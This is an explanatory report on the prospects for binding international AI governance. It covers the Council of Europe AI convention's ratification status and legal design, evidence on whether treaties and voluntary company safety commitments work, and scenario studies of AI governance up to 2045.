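# The future of binding international AI governance: scenarios for the next twenty years

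## What is binding international AI governance, and what exists today?

International AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and shared understandings through which states try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence across borders. Most of it is soft law, meaning declarations, principles, codes and recommendations that create expectations but no legal obligations. A binding rule is one that a state is legally required to follow because it has consented to it, normally by ratifying a treaty. The only treaty that deals specifically with AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. As of October 2026, it had not entered into force.

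Whether states will take on more such obligations by the mid-2040s and comply with them depends partly on what counts as binding. A treaty can bind a state but leave its duties vague, or define those duties clearly but give no court or agency the power to act on a breach.

### How a state becomes bound

The AI convention took about five years to develop. According to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, one committee began studying the feasibility of a treaty in 2019, and a successor committee drafted and negotiated it from 2022. The 46 members worked with the EU, the organisation's observers (Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States), and Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. China and India are not on that list. The organisation adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to *Council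 of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), by the advocacy group CAIDP. Adoption fixes a treaty's wording but does not legally bind any state.

The Council of Europe (2024) next opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. A state that signs announces that it intends to join. Under general treaty law, it should not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to do so, but it is not yet bound by the duties in the text.

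Those duties depend on ratification, the formal act by which a signatory agrees to be bound, and domestic politics can affect this step. The EU signed on the day the treaty opened for signature but then needed its own institutions' approval. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reported a vote of 455 to 101 in favour, with 74 abstentions. Ministers then approved the conclusion of the treaty on 21 April 2026 through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May, twenty months after signing.

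That was a favourable case, because the EU had passed its own AI Act before it signed. Switzerland has to write its law before it can ratify. In *AI regulation* (2025), the Swiss Federal Council announced that it intended to ratify and to amend Swiss law accordingly, and it signed the following month. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a page of the federal communications office (OFCOM), officials are still drafting an act on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Public consultation is scheduled for spring 2027, and parliament can only take up the act after that. A willing government with a functioning legislature may therefore need three years or more between signature and ratification.

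A ratified treaty binds its parties only once it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. Because the treaty obliges states, it affects companies only through national law, a step called domestic implementation. Some states legislate before they ratify, as Switzerland plans to do. Others ratify first, and until they legislate, they are bound internationally while little has changed at home.

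### Why binding does not mean enforceable

The standard tool for comparing international rules comes from political science. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe how law-like an arrangement is along three dimensions:

- **Obligation** is the degree to which a rule legally binds states, so that international law governs their conduct under it.
- **Precision** is the degree to which the rule defines unambiguously what they must do, may do or must not do.
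- **Delegation** is the degree to which states have given third parties, such as courts, arbitrators or agencies, the authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

International agreements differ in how binding they are, how precise they are and how much authority they delegate, and each of these can vary without the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, contains fairly precise commitments that governments expressly refused to make legally binding.

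The test ban shows that a treaty can be binding without being enforceable. Its parties have a legal obligation to each other to comply, but no court is in place to order them to do so. Abbott and colleagues leave coercion by a central authority out of their definition because almost no international institution would meet that requirement. They also leave out compliance so that researchers can study whether more law-like rules increase it.

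A treaty obligation has consequences even if nobody enforces it. A state may not drop a commitment because its preferences have changed, and it cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse. If it breaches the commitment and causes injury, it owes reparation. Governments also have to argue from the treaty's text, purpose and exceptions, and cannot simply appeal to their interests. Where no court has jurisdiction, an injured state can protest, negotiate, or take proportionate measures of its own, such as suspending aid or withdrawing a trade concession.

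That last remedy works better for some subjects than for others. According to Abbott and colleagues, only a state injured by a breach has standing to complain. When a government breaks a trade rule, foreign exporters lose money and their governments can retaliate in kind. But no other state suffers an obvious loss if a government lets a public agency use a discriminatory AI system on its own residents, and retaliating by mistreating one's own population would make little sense. A human rights treaty on AI therefore relies more on courts and supervisory bodies than a trade agreement does.

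Vague wording makes the dependence worse. Domestic legislatures often write loose standards, such as a duty of due care, and rely on judges to decide over time what they require. Internationally there is seldom a judge, so the governments that imprecise rules are supposed to govern mostly interpret those rules for themselves.

### What the AI convention requires

The convention covers activities across the life cycle of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its scope does not depend on the type of model or its level of capability, and it contains no numerical thresholds. The Council of Europe says the convention avoids regulating technology as such so that the text will last.

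Most of its duties require each party to "adopt or maintain" certain measures. Article 4 requires measures to ensure consistency with human rights obligations, and Article 5 requires measures to protect the integrity of democratic institutions and processes. Articles 7 to 13 set out principles on dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation.

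The duties towards individuals are more concrete. Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, each party must ensure that relevant information about the system is documented and is sufficient for affected people to contest a decision the system made or substantially informed. Each party must also ensure that those people can complain to a competent authority. Parties must also seek to ensure, as the context requires, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

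Under Article 16, parties must have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks, including monitoring and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Parties must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but a party that does this and bans nothing has still complied.

The exemptions take out much of what worries people who follow advanced AI:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The text names nobody other than the party itself to decide what falls under this heading. The European Convention on Human Rights also allows exceptions for security, but there a court supervises them.
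- **National defence.** Defence lies outside the convention altogether. States discuss autonomous weapons in a separate UN forum.
- **Research and development.** The convention does not cover work on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party thus has no general duty to supervise the training of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, before release. It does have to share relevant information with other parties, "as appropriate", including on risks that have arisen in research.

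### The choice over private companies

Companies build most advanced AI, so how the Council of Europe's AI convention treats the private sector matters more than any single principle in it. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the convention's coverage of public authorities and private actors to its negotiation within the Council of Europe. Under Article 3(1)(a), every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the convention's purpose. A party can do this by applying the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to those actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may amend the declaration at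 any time.

Three signatories have so far declared how they will cover private actors, and the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces their declarations in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway declared only that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. The EU will use the AI Act to apply those chapters to companies that place AI systems on its market, make them available or use them there. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but named none, and its declaration almost repeats the wording of Article 3(1)(b).

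A Ukrainian firm and a Norwegian firm could therefore sell the same product under the same treaty while their governments had quite different obligations regarding it. The EU's route has a different weakness: the EU meets its obligations through the AI Act, so amending the Act changes what the EU does in practice under the treaty, even though the treaty text stays the same.

### The Conference of the Parties

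Once the convention is in force, representatives of the parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties. They will exchange information, consider amendments, make recommendations on interpretation and help settle disputes amicably. Each party must report to the Conference on what it has done about public authorities and private actors, first within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference decides the format of the reports.

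The Conference has no power to inspect a laboratory, order a change in national law or impose a penalty. It can restrict a state's participation in its work if the Council of Europe has expelled that state, or broken off relations with it, over serious violations of the organisation's basic principles. This sanction does not depend on how the state handles AI. The Conference also cannot amend the text by majority vote. An amendment needs the approval of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

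### Where the convention stands

As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe members: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Five are non-member states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU has also signed and is the only signatory to have ratified, as the Council of Europe (2026) confirmed in its notice of 15 May. No EU member state has signed in its own name.

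The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three member states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. If the four ratified on 15 December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

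The threshold is a number of governments, regardless of how much AI their companies build. Ratification by the EU, Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay would be enough to bring the convention into force. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan would not be bound until they ratified it themselves. China cannot join at present, because only members, the EU and the non-members that took part in drafting may sign. Other states need an invitation, which can be issued only after the convention enters into force and with the unanimous consent of the parties.

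Some web pages misstate the treaty's status. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) wrongly gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and wrongly names the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified, and France does not appear among the signatories. The Dutch Treaty Database's dated log of changes records only one ratification, the EU's. The Council of Europe's own page can also mislead a little because it lists the EU under "Parties", although strictly a treaty has no parties until it is in force.

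### Scoring the convention

Abbott and colleagues wrote long before the AI convention, but their indicators apply to it without much strain.

The instrument rates high on obligation because it is a convention, uses the language of duty and requires ratification. It permits only one reservation, which lets federal states take account of the powers of their constituent states or provinces. A finer scale would show more variation between articles. The duty to report is unconditional, but the duty to provide remedies applies only so far as a party's other international obligations already require them and its legal system allows. Article 13, on test environments for new systems, merely calls on parties to enable them "as appropriate". Any party can leave, without giving a reason, on a little over three months' notice.

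The convention scores low on precision. Abbott and colleagues quote a much more precise rule from the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, that a mission's archives are inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". It is far easier to tell whether someone has broken that rule than whether a government has done enough to "respect human dignity and individual autonomy" in relation to AI. The vagueness is probably deliberate, as it usually is where states disagree or guard their freedom of action. The AI convention's preamble leaves room for later agreements on specific issues, which could be more precise.

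Delegation is also low, though this score is the most open to argument. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and no tribunal has compulsory jurisdiction under the convention. The Conference can make recommendations but not binding decisions. The case for a higher score rests on Article 26, which requires each party to set up or designate an independent domestic oversight body with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Abbott and colleagues count authority given to domestic courts and agencies as delegation, so a state that created a strong regulator under Article 26 would have delegated real authority. But the state chooses the body and writes its mandate, and the body oversees the obligations only as the state has implemented them. Residents of Council of Europe members can also go to the European Court of Human Rights if a use of AI violates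 the European Convention on Human Rights, but that route already exists independently of the AI treaty.

Abbott and colleagues give the same high, low, low score to another Council of Europe treaty, the framework convention on national minorities, and to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. States added a precise protocol to the ozone convention two years later, so a low score at the start does not determine how a treaty develops. But it does describe what states have been willing to sign on AI so far.

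### The instruments that bind nobody

Everything else at the international level is soft law. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it is the legislation of one bloc, and the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI are advisory. A UN advisory body on AI found "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" but no comprehensive, representative global framework. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites that finding and adds that companies and civil society groups take part in many of these initiatives, while states still make the decisive choices about agendas, texts and implementation. Governments have therefore had many chances to accept legal duties and have nearly always chosen softer commitments instead.

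These texts are not binding because of their form. States normally frame an instrument as a recommendation or guideline when they do not intend to create legal obligations, and the UN General Assembly has no formal power to legislate for its members. Abbott and colleagues still warn against dismissing such texts. Over time, a non-binding declaration can shape what states do and expect of each other, and it can lead to customary law or a later treaty.

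| Instrument | Who takes part | Why it does not bind |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019) | OECD members, and other states that choose to adhere | It is a recommendation |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | UNESCO's member states | It is a recommendation |
| G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct (2023) | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU | It is a voluntary code, addressed to AI developers |
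| AI Safety Summit declaration, Bletchley Park (2023) | 28 countries, among them the United States and China, and the EU | It is a political statement |
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague (2023) | States at the REAIM summit on military AI, including the United States and China | It is a political statement |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI for sustainable development, and Global Digital Compact (both 2024) | All UN member states | The Assembly cannot legislate for its members |

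## Do binding rules work better than voluntary ones?

People who call for a stronger AI treaty assume that governments behave differently once they have accepted a legal duty. Researchers have looked for such effects in other fields and found few outside trade and finance. Voluntary promises are not necessarily better, because AI companies have only partly kept theirs.

### What treaties have achieved in other fields

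The broadest test is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Steven Hoffman and co-authors in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects quantitatively, as Hoffman described in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of those studies went into the pooled estimates, one of its authors told the magazine Nautilus.

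All the studies concerned treaties among more than two countries. Their outcomes ranged from trade to child labour, so the team put them on one scale by converting each result into a Z-statistic, normally an estimated effect divided by its standard error. A value near zero means the effect could not be distinguished from chance. A Z-statistic also grows with sample size, so it is a poor measure of how much good a treaty did.

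In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance showed measurable progress towards their goals, while those on security, the environment, human rights, maritime matters and humanitarian crises showed none. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade even had two of the largest intended effects on social outcomes, reducing child labour and easing migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record, with child labour rising. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that a breach will have few consequences.

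For treaties outside trade and finance, the team also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency requirements, and enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. The team had already planned this comparison in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

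This finding suggests that the Council of Europe's AI convention may have little effect, because it is a human rights treaty that relies on reporting and domestic oversight and has no penalty for a breach. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties of this kind are unlikely to be worth the effort. This recommendation goes further than their evidence. As they acknowledge, the areas without measurable effects include treaties that researchers have barely studied, and 82 studies are very few compared with the 250,000 or more treaties in existence. Governments also choose whether to include enforcement in a treaty, and they may accept it mainly where they already expect to comply. The team did not compare treaties with voluntary codes, so a treaty's failure does not show that a code would have done better.

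Specialists in human rights law still disagree about whether treaties improve human rights practice. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* reports that some scholars find ratification is associated with better practice under the right conditions. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that such findings can be spurious, because ratifications and human rights scores both follow trends over time, and two trending series can look related when neither affects the other. This error would make treaties look more effective than they are.

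Oddly, studies that measured a treaty's impact from signature found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. If the AI convention followed this pattern, it would already have had most of its influence on its 21 signatories. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may itself change what governments regard as normal. Governments may also sign after they have already decided to change course, in which case the measured effect comes from that earlier decision rather than from the treaty.

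### Easy promises and hard ones

A treaty can fail even when everyone obeys it. Members of the international whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), which gives this example, also argues that states generally tend to keep their treaties.

Chayes and Chayes give several reasons why states tend to comply with treaties. A state can stay out of a treaty that does not suit it, and during negotiations it shapes the terms and sometimes revises its view of its own interests. Reconsidering whether each rule still serves those interests would take up officials' time, so they follow the rules by default. Bureaucracies are also used to following rules, and an official who proposes an open violation has to persuade reluctant colleagues. Chayes and Chayes treat this tendency as a working assumption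 and say that it could not be proved by counting. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

Chayes and Chayes argue that most breaches are not deliberate. They happen because the treaty's wording is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to carry out its duties, or social and economic conditions change. Chayes and Chayes therefore favour better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency. They have little faith in sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

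Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, called this the managerial school and disputed its conclusion. They accepted that compliance was high and that enforcement had little to do with it. But states choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. High compliance may therefore only show that states promised roughly what they would have done anyway.

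Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsals have harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either place, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra short of rehearsal time will pick easier music, so she can learn very little from the number of mistakes unless she accounts for the difficulty of the programme.

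Downs and colleagues define a treaty's *depth of cooperation* as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For a pollution treaty, that is the gap between the permitted level of pollution and the level that would have existed with no treaty. Nobody can observe the second level, so researchers estimate it from the situation at signature or from earlier trends, and Downs and colleagues admit that both estimates are crude. They argue that deeper treaties give states more to gain from cheating and so need heavier punishment to hold. In their worked example with tariffs, two rounds of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

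By this measure, the AI convention is shallow for the EU, the party that has gone furthest with it. The EU intends to meet its obligations concerning companies through the AI Act, which it passed before signing the convention. As long as the Act stands, the EU can comply fully with the convention, but that compliance would not be evidence of how it would treat an obligation it disliked.

The managerial diagnosis still seems right for much of what the convention requires. A government with no AI regulator and a duty to "address risks and impacts" can easily fall short without meaning to, and money and advice would help it more than a threat. But the diagnosis seems wrong for a treaty that limited the training of frontier AI, because a state that secretly broke the limit might gain a great deal. Such a treaty would be closer to a disarmament treaty. *Strategies for achieving global collective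 action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that all states have an interest in whether any single state keeps a disarmament commitment, which is why independent inspection is so important there. Human rights treaties, which lack that mutual stake, usually rely on reporting, monitoring and individual complaints.

Reporting is a weak tool if states assess themselves. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* reports that experts routinely challenge states' annual self-assessments of pandemic preparedness as open to manipulation, and that a voluntary external evaluation has seen limited use. The AI convention also starts with reports that governments write about themselves.

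### Why states choose soft law anyway

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that states use hard law when they need others to trust their commitments. Breaking a legal commitment has worse consequences for a state than dropping a political one, because it damages the state's reputation and gives other parties legal grounds to respond. Soft law is easier to negotiate and limits national sovereignty less. It is also easier to revise, which is useful when nobody knows how a problem will develop. Most arrangements fall between the two, and *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) uses the same continuum to classify AI instruments.

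Binding rules do take longer to make than voluntary ones. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Negotiations also slow down as more parties take part. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the 125 parties in the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

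But a quick agreement is of little use if nobody acts on it. The World Health Organization has a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports on interviews in four high-income countries four years after the code was adopted. Most informants said the code had not significantly changed policy or regulation, and an earlier evaluation, eleven months after adoption, had found much the same. This is a small study of people's impressions, but it suggests that soft law, like a human rights treaty, can be adopted without changing what governments do.

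The WHO's tobacco convention shows how a binding treaty can help a government defend its own regulations. Uruguay relied on it to defend a tobacco-control measure in a legal dispute, and *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes the treaty as of paramount importance to that defence. A government that regulates an AI company may one day want similar support. The convention also began as a framework to which the parties could add protocols. They adopted one on illicit trade in 2012, but it did not enter into force until 2018, a delay that would be long for AI rules because the technology changes so quickly.

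### Wide membership or deep duties

Even if a treaty is legally binding, no world government can force a state to join it or stay in it, so the treaty itself has to give its members a reason to stay. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

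Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and each one that restrains itself loses 5 units but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 2. No country will restrain itself alone, because it would lose 5 to gain 2. If three do it together, each receives 6 and comes out 1 ahead. All three will stay, because if one left, the other two would receive only 4 each, less than the 5 they lose, and would give up too. The country that left would then lose its gain of 1. A fourth country will not join, because it receives 6 as an outsider, while as a member it would receive 8, lose 5 and keep 3. The agreement stops at three members, although each country would be 195 better off with all 100 taking part than with no agreement.

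If the cost of restraint rises to 189, the same reasoning gives a stable group of 95, but each member is still only 1 better off, and even full participation would leave each country just 11 better off. This illustrates Barrett's result that self-enforcing agreements attract many members mainly where cooperation achieves little. The result depends on the model's set-up, and real treaties can change the incentives. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with states outside it, which made staying out expensive.

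Negotiators face a similar choice between keeping duties strict, which loses reluctant states, and weakening them until those states join. Cihon and colleagues cite the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, whose negotiators kept legal obligations to a minimum so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. This weakened the treaty for every party, and the United States withdrew anyway.

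Few countries have companies at the frontier of AI, so a treaty among them could cover most of the relevant development. But Cihon and colleagues note that the leading states may be the ones most averse to global regulation. They mention a proposal to regulate military AI through separate treaties, for example on testing standards or liability, so that powerful states could ratify at least some of them.

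### How AI companies have kept their promises

The part of the voluntary approach to AI that researchers have measured is companies' promises to governments, rather than agreements between states. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, covering areas such as safety testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two team members independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

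The 16 companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model, with 11 scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits their company scores.

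These scores can be too low or too high. A company that protects its weights well scores zero if it keeps quiet about it, even for good reason. Labelling AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

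Here too, companies may have kept some commitments that they would have met without promising anything. Every company reported what its models can do, for example, and Wang and colleagues observe that the market rewards this anyway. There is no record of what the companies would have done without the commitments, so a score of 53% does not show how much the commitments changed their behavior.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies, and later 20, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). When that summit took place in February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most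 of the original 16 had missed at least part of the promise.

Twelve of the 20 signatory companies eventually published frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that did not, including all three Chinese signatories. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name only six of the eight.

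Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low marks. Phrases such as "may consider" lowered scores because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken a promise to consider something. The scores are based on what companies wrote and are little guide to what they did. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document containing them.

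The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, publishes a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported an objection from Mistral, which came last. Mistral argues that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download, since their customers add their own safety controls.

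| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Score for safety framework, 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Fourth of nine |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
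| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | No framework | F |

The columns measure different things, so Anthropic can have 80% in one and 34% in the next. The most telling finding in the 2026 index is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers' low opinion of this reflects their views on AI risk, but anyone can check the change by comparing old and new versions of the policies. A company can rewrite a voluntary pledge without anyone else's agreement whenever keeping it becomes burdensome.

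Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, including the four that had retreated on pausing. The new documents sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. The companies did more of what the law was about to require while cutting back on what it left to their discretion, though one episode cannot prove that the law was the cause.

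## How do scenario studies picture AI governance in 2035 to 2045?

Past treaties and company promises provide little evidence about AI governance in the 2040s, so people thinking that far ahead write scenarios. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, which its writers do not claim is the most likely. A forecast, by contrast, states how probable an outcome is by a given date.

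Several scenarios include binding AI governance, ranging from a licensing treaty with on-site inspections to a world state. It usually follows a crisis that the writers chose to include. Few scenario studies cover 2035 to 2045, and the most detailed ones about AI stop between 2029 and 2032.

### From uncertain drivers to a story

Scenario writers usually start by listing drivers, which are hard-to-predict factors that could shape the future. They then turn the list into a few distinct scenarios. The simplest way is to pick two drivers, treat each as high or low, and cross them in a grid, so that each of the four cells becomes a scenario.

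The OECD (2024), whose members are mostly rich democracies, used a two-by-two grid to map futures of global AI governance, with safety and responsibility on one axis and inclusion and access on the other. In the ideal scenario, the governance system secures both and trustworthy AI benefits everyone, while in the worst case it secures neither. In the other two scenarios, which the OECD calls suboptimal, the system pursues one goal at the expense of the other.

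A writer turns a cell into a story by asking what could produce that combination and what would follow from it. In an invented example for the cell with high safety and low inclusion, governments let only companies that pass expensive audits train the most capable models. The audits catch dangerous systems, but only a few firms in a few countries can afford them. Everyone else has to buy access on those firms' terms. Poorer countries then have little reason to support the arrangement, and some may try to get around it.

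The OECD built a meeting of its Global Strategy Group around the scenarios in October 2024. Non-members, business and trade unions joined the members for the first part, and participants discussed what each scenario would mean for development, jobs, competition and the balance of power. According to the OECD (2025), scenarios from its Expert Group on AI Futures were a key input. That group had identified and ranked more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy needs, very few of which can fit in a grid with two axes.

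Another weakness of the OECD's axes, for anyone interested in treaties, is that neither shows whether the rules are binding. The ideal world could rest on treaties or on voluntary standards. Both axes are goals, so the grid sorts futures by how well things turn out and doesn't explain what would lead governments to each one.

Morphological analysis can handle more factors. The analyst lists the possible values of each factor, forms every combination, and removes those that contain an inconsistent pair of values. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of what traces of technology distant astronomers might detect, applied the method to economics, politics and society a thousand years from now. Three combinations remained, and the researchers had a language model write descriptions of them.

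The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built scenarios for advanced AI from nine factors, narrowed down from 25. It defined each factor so that it either happens or does not. One is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement to restrict the development of AI above some threshold. Another is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, and a third is whether the United States and China have both launched large state-backed projects to beat each other.

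Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The team considered an arms race unrealistic unless AI could speed up AI research, which rules out 128 of them. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download) cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse interests policymakers more. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and revised them with comments from 20 experts. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each.

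### Four worlds in 2045

An article in the journal *AI & Society* looks as far ahead as 2045. According to *Four visions on the future of global governance, AI, and climate change*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, the article takes four forms of world order from the study of international relations and matches each with a path for greenhouse gas emissions and a path for AI.

| World order in 2045 | Emissions | AI |
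|---|---|---|
| Corporate anarchy, in which markets and powerful companies dominate | High | Unrestricted acceleration |
| Decentralised cooperation through shared norms | Medium | Restraint |
| Formal regimes, in which states cooperate under agreed rules | Medium | Rapid acceleration |
| World state | Low | Controlled, intensive use |

In *Under a Texan Sun*, the story of corporate anarchy, states have lost most of their influence and legitimacy to companies such as Neos, which began with deals, acquired military AI and took over parts of the US armed forces. Much of the world is hot and dry, and Neos sells places in enclosed biospheres with a stable climate. Its projects make the weather more erratic elsewhere, and a rival called Alisafe mobilises against it. Treaties bind states, so they would lose most of their effect in such a world even if nobody repealed them.

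The opposite scenario is a world state in which an elected global body, the Planetary Intelligence Division, decides which AI projects get priority. Most AI infrastructure serves a carbon capture programme. The world state grew out of crises involving AI and autonomous weapons. These crises turned the public against uncontrolled AI and led to a UN treaty banning autonomous weapons in 2035, the only conventional AI treaty in the scenario. By 2045, the world government controls AI directly and no longer needs separate states' consent.

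The two middle worlds matter most for the future of binding rules because they differ mainly in how states cooperate. The world of shared norms draws on the English School, which sees states as a society with common expectations of proper conduct, and it would rely on soft law. The world of formal regimes draws on neoliberal institutionalism, which stresses negotiated rules and institutions, so treaties fit most naturally there. Yet the article pairs the world of norms with restraint and the world of regimes with rapid acceleration.

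Climate policy may explain the choice. OwnYourAI attributes existing climate governance, including the Paris Agreement, to neoliberal institutionalism, and adds that the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C looks increasingly unrealistic. Someone with that example in mind could easily picture many formal AI rules that restrain very little.

The pairing is still a choice, since four forms of governance, three emission paths and four AI paths can combine in 48 ways and the article describes only four. The 44 it leaves out include formal regimes with restraint. Because governance, climate and AI all change from story to story, readers also cannot tell which of them causes each outcome.

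### Five scenarios that end by 2032

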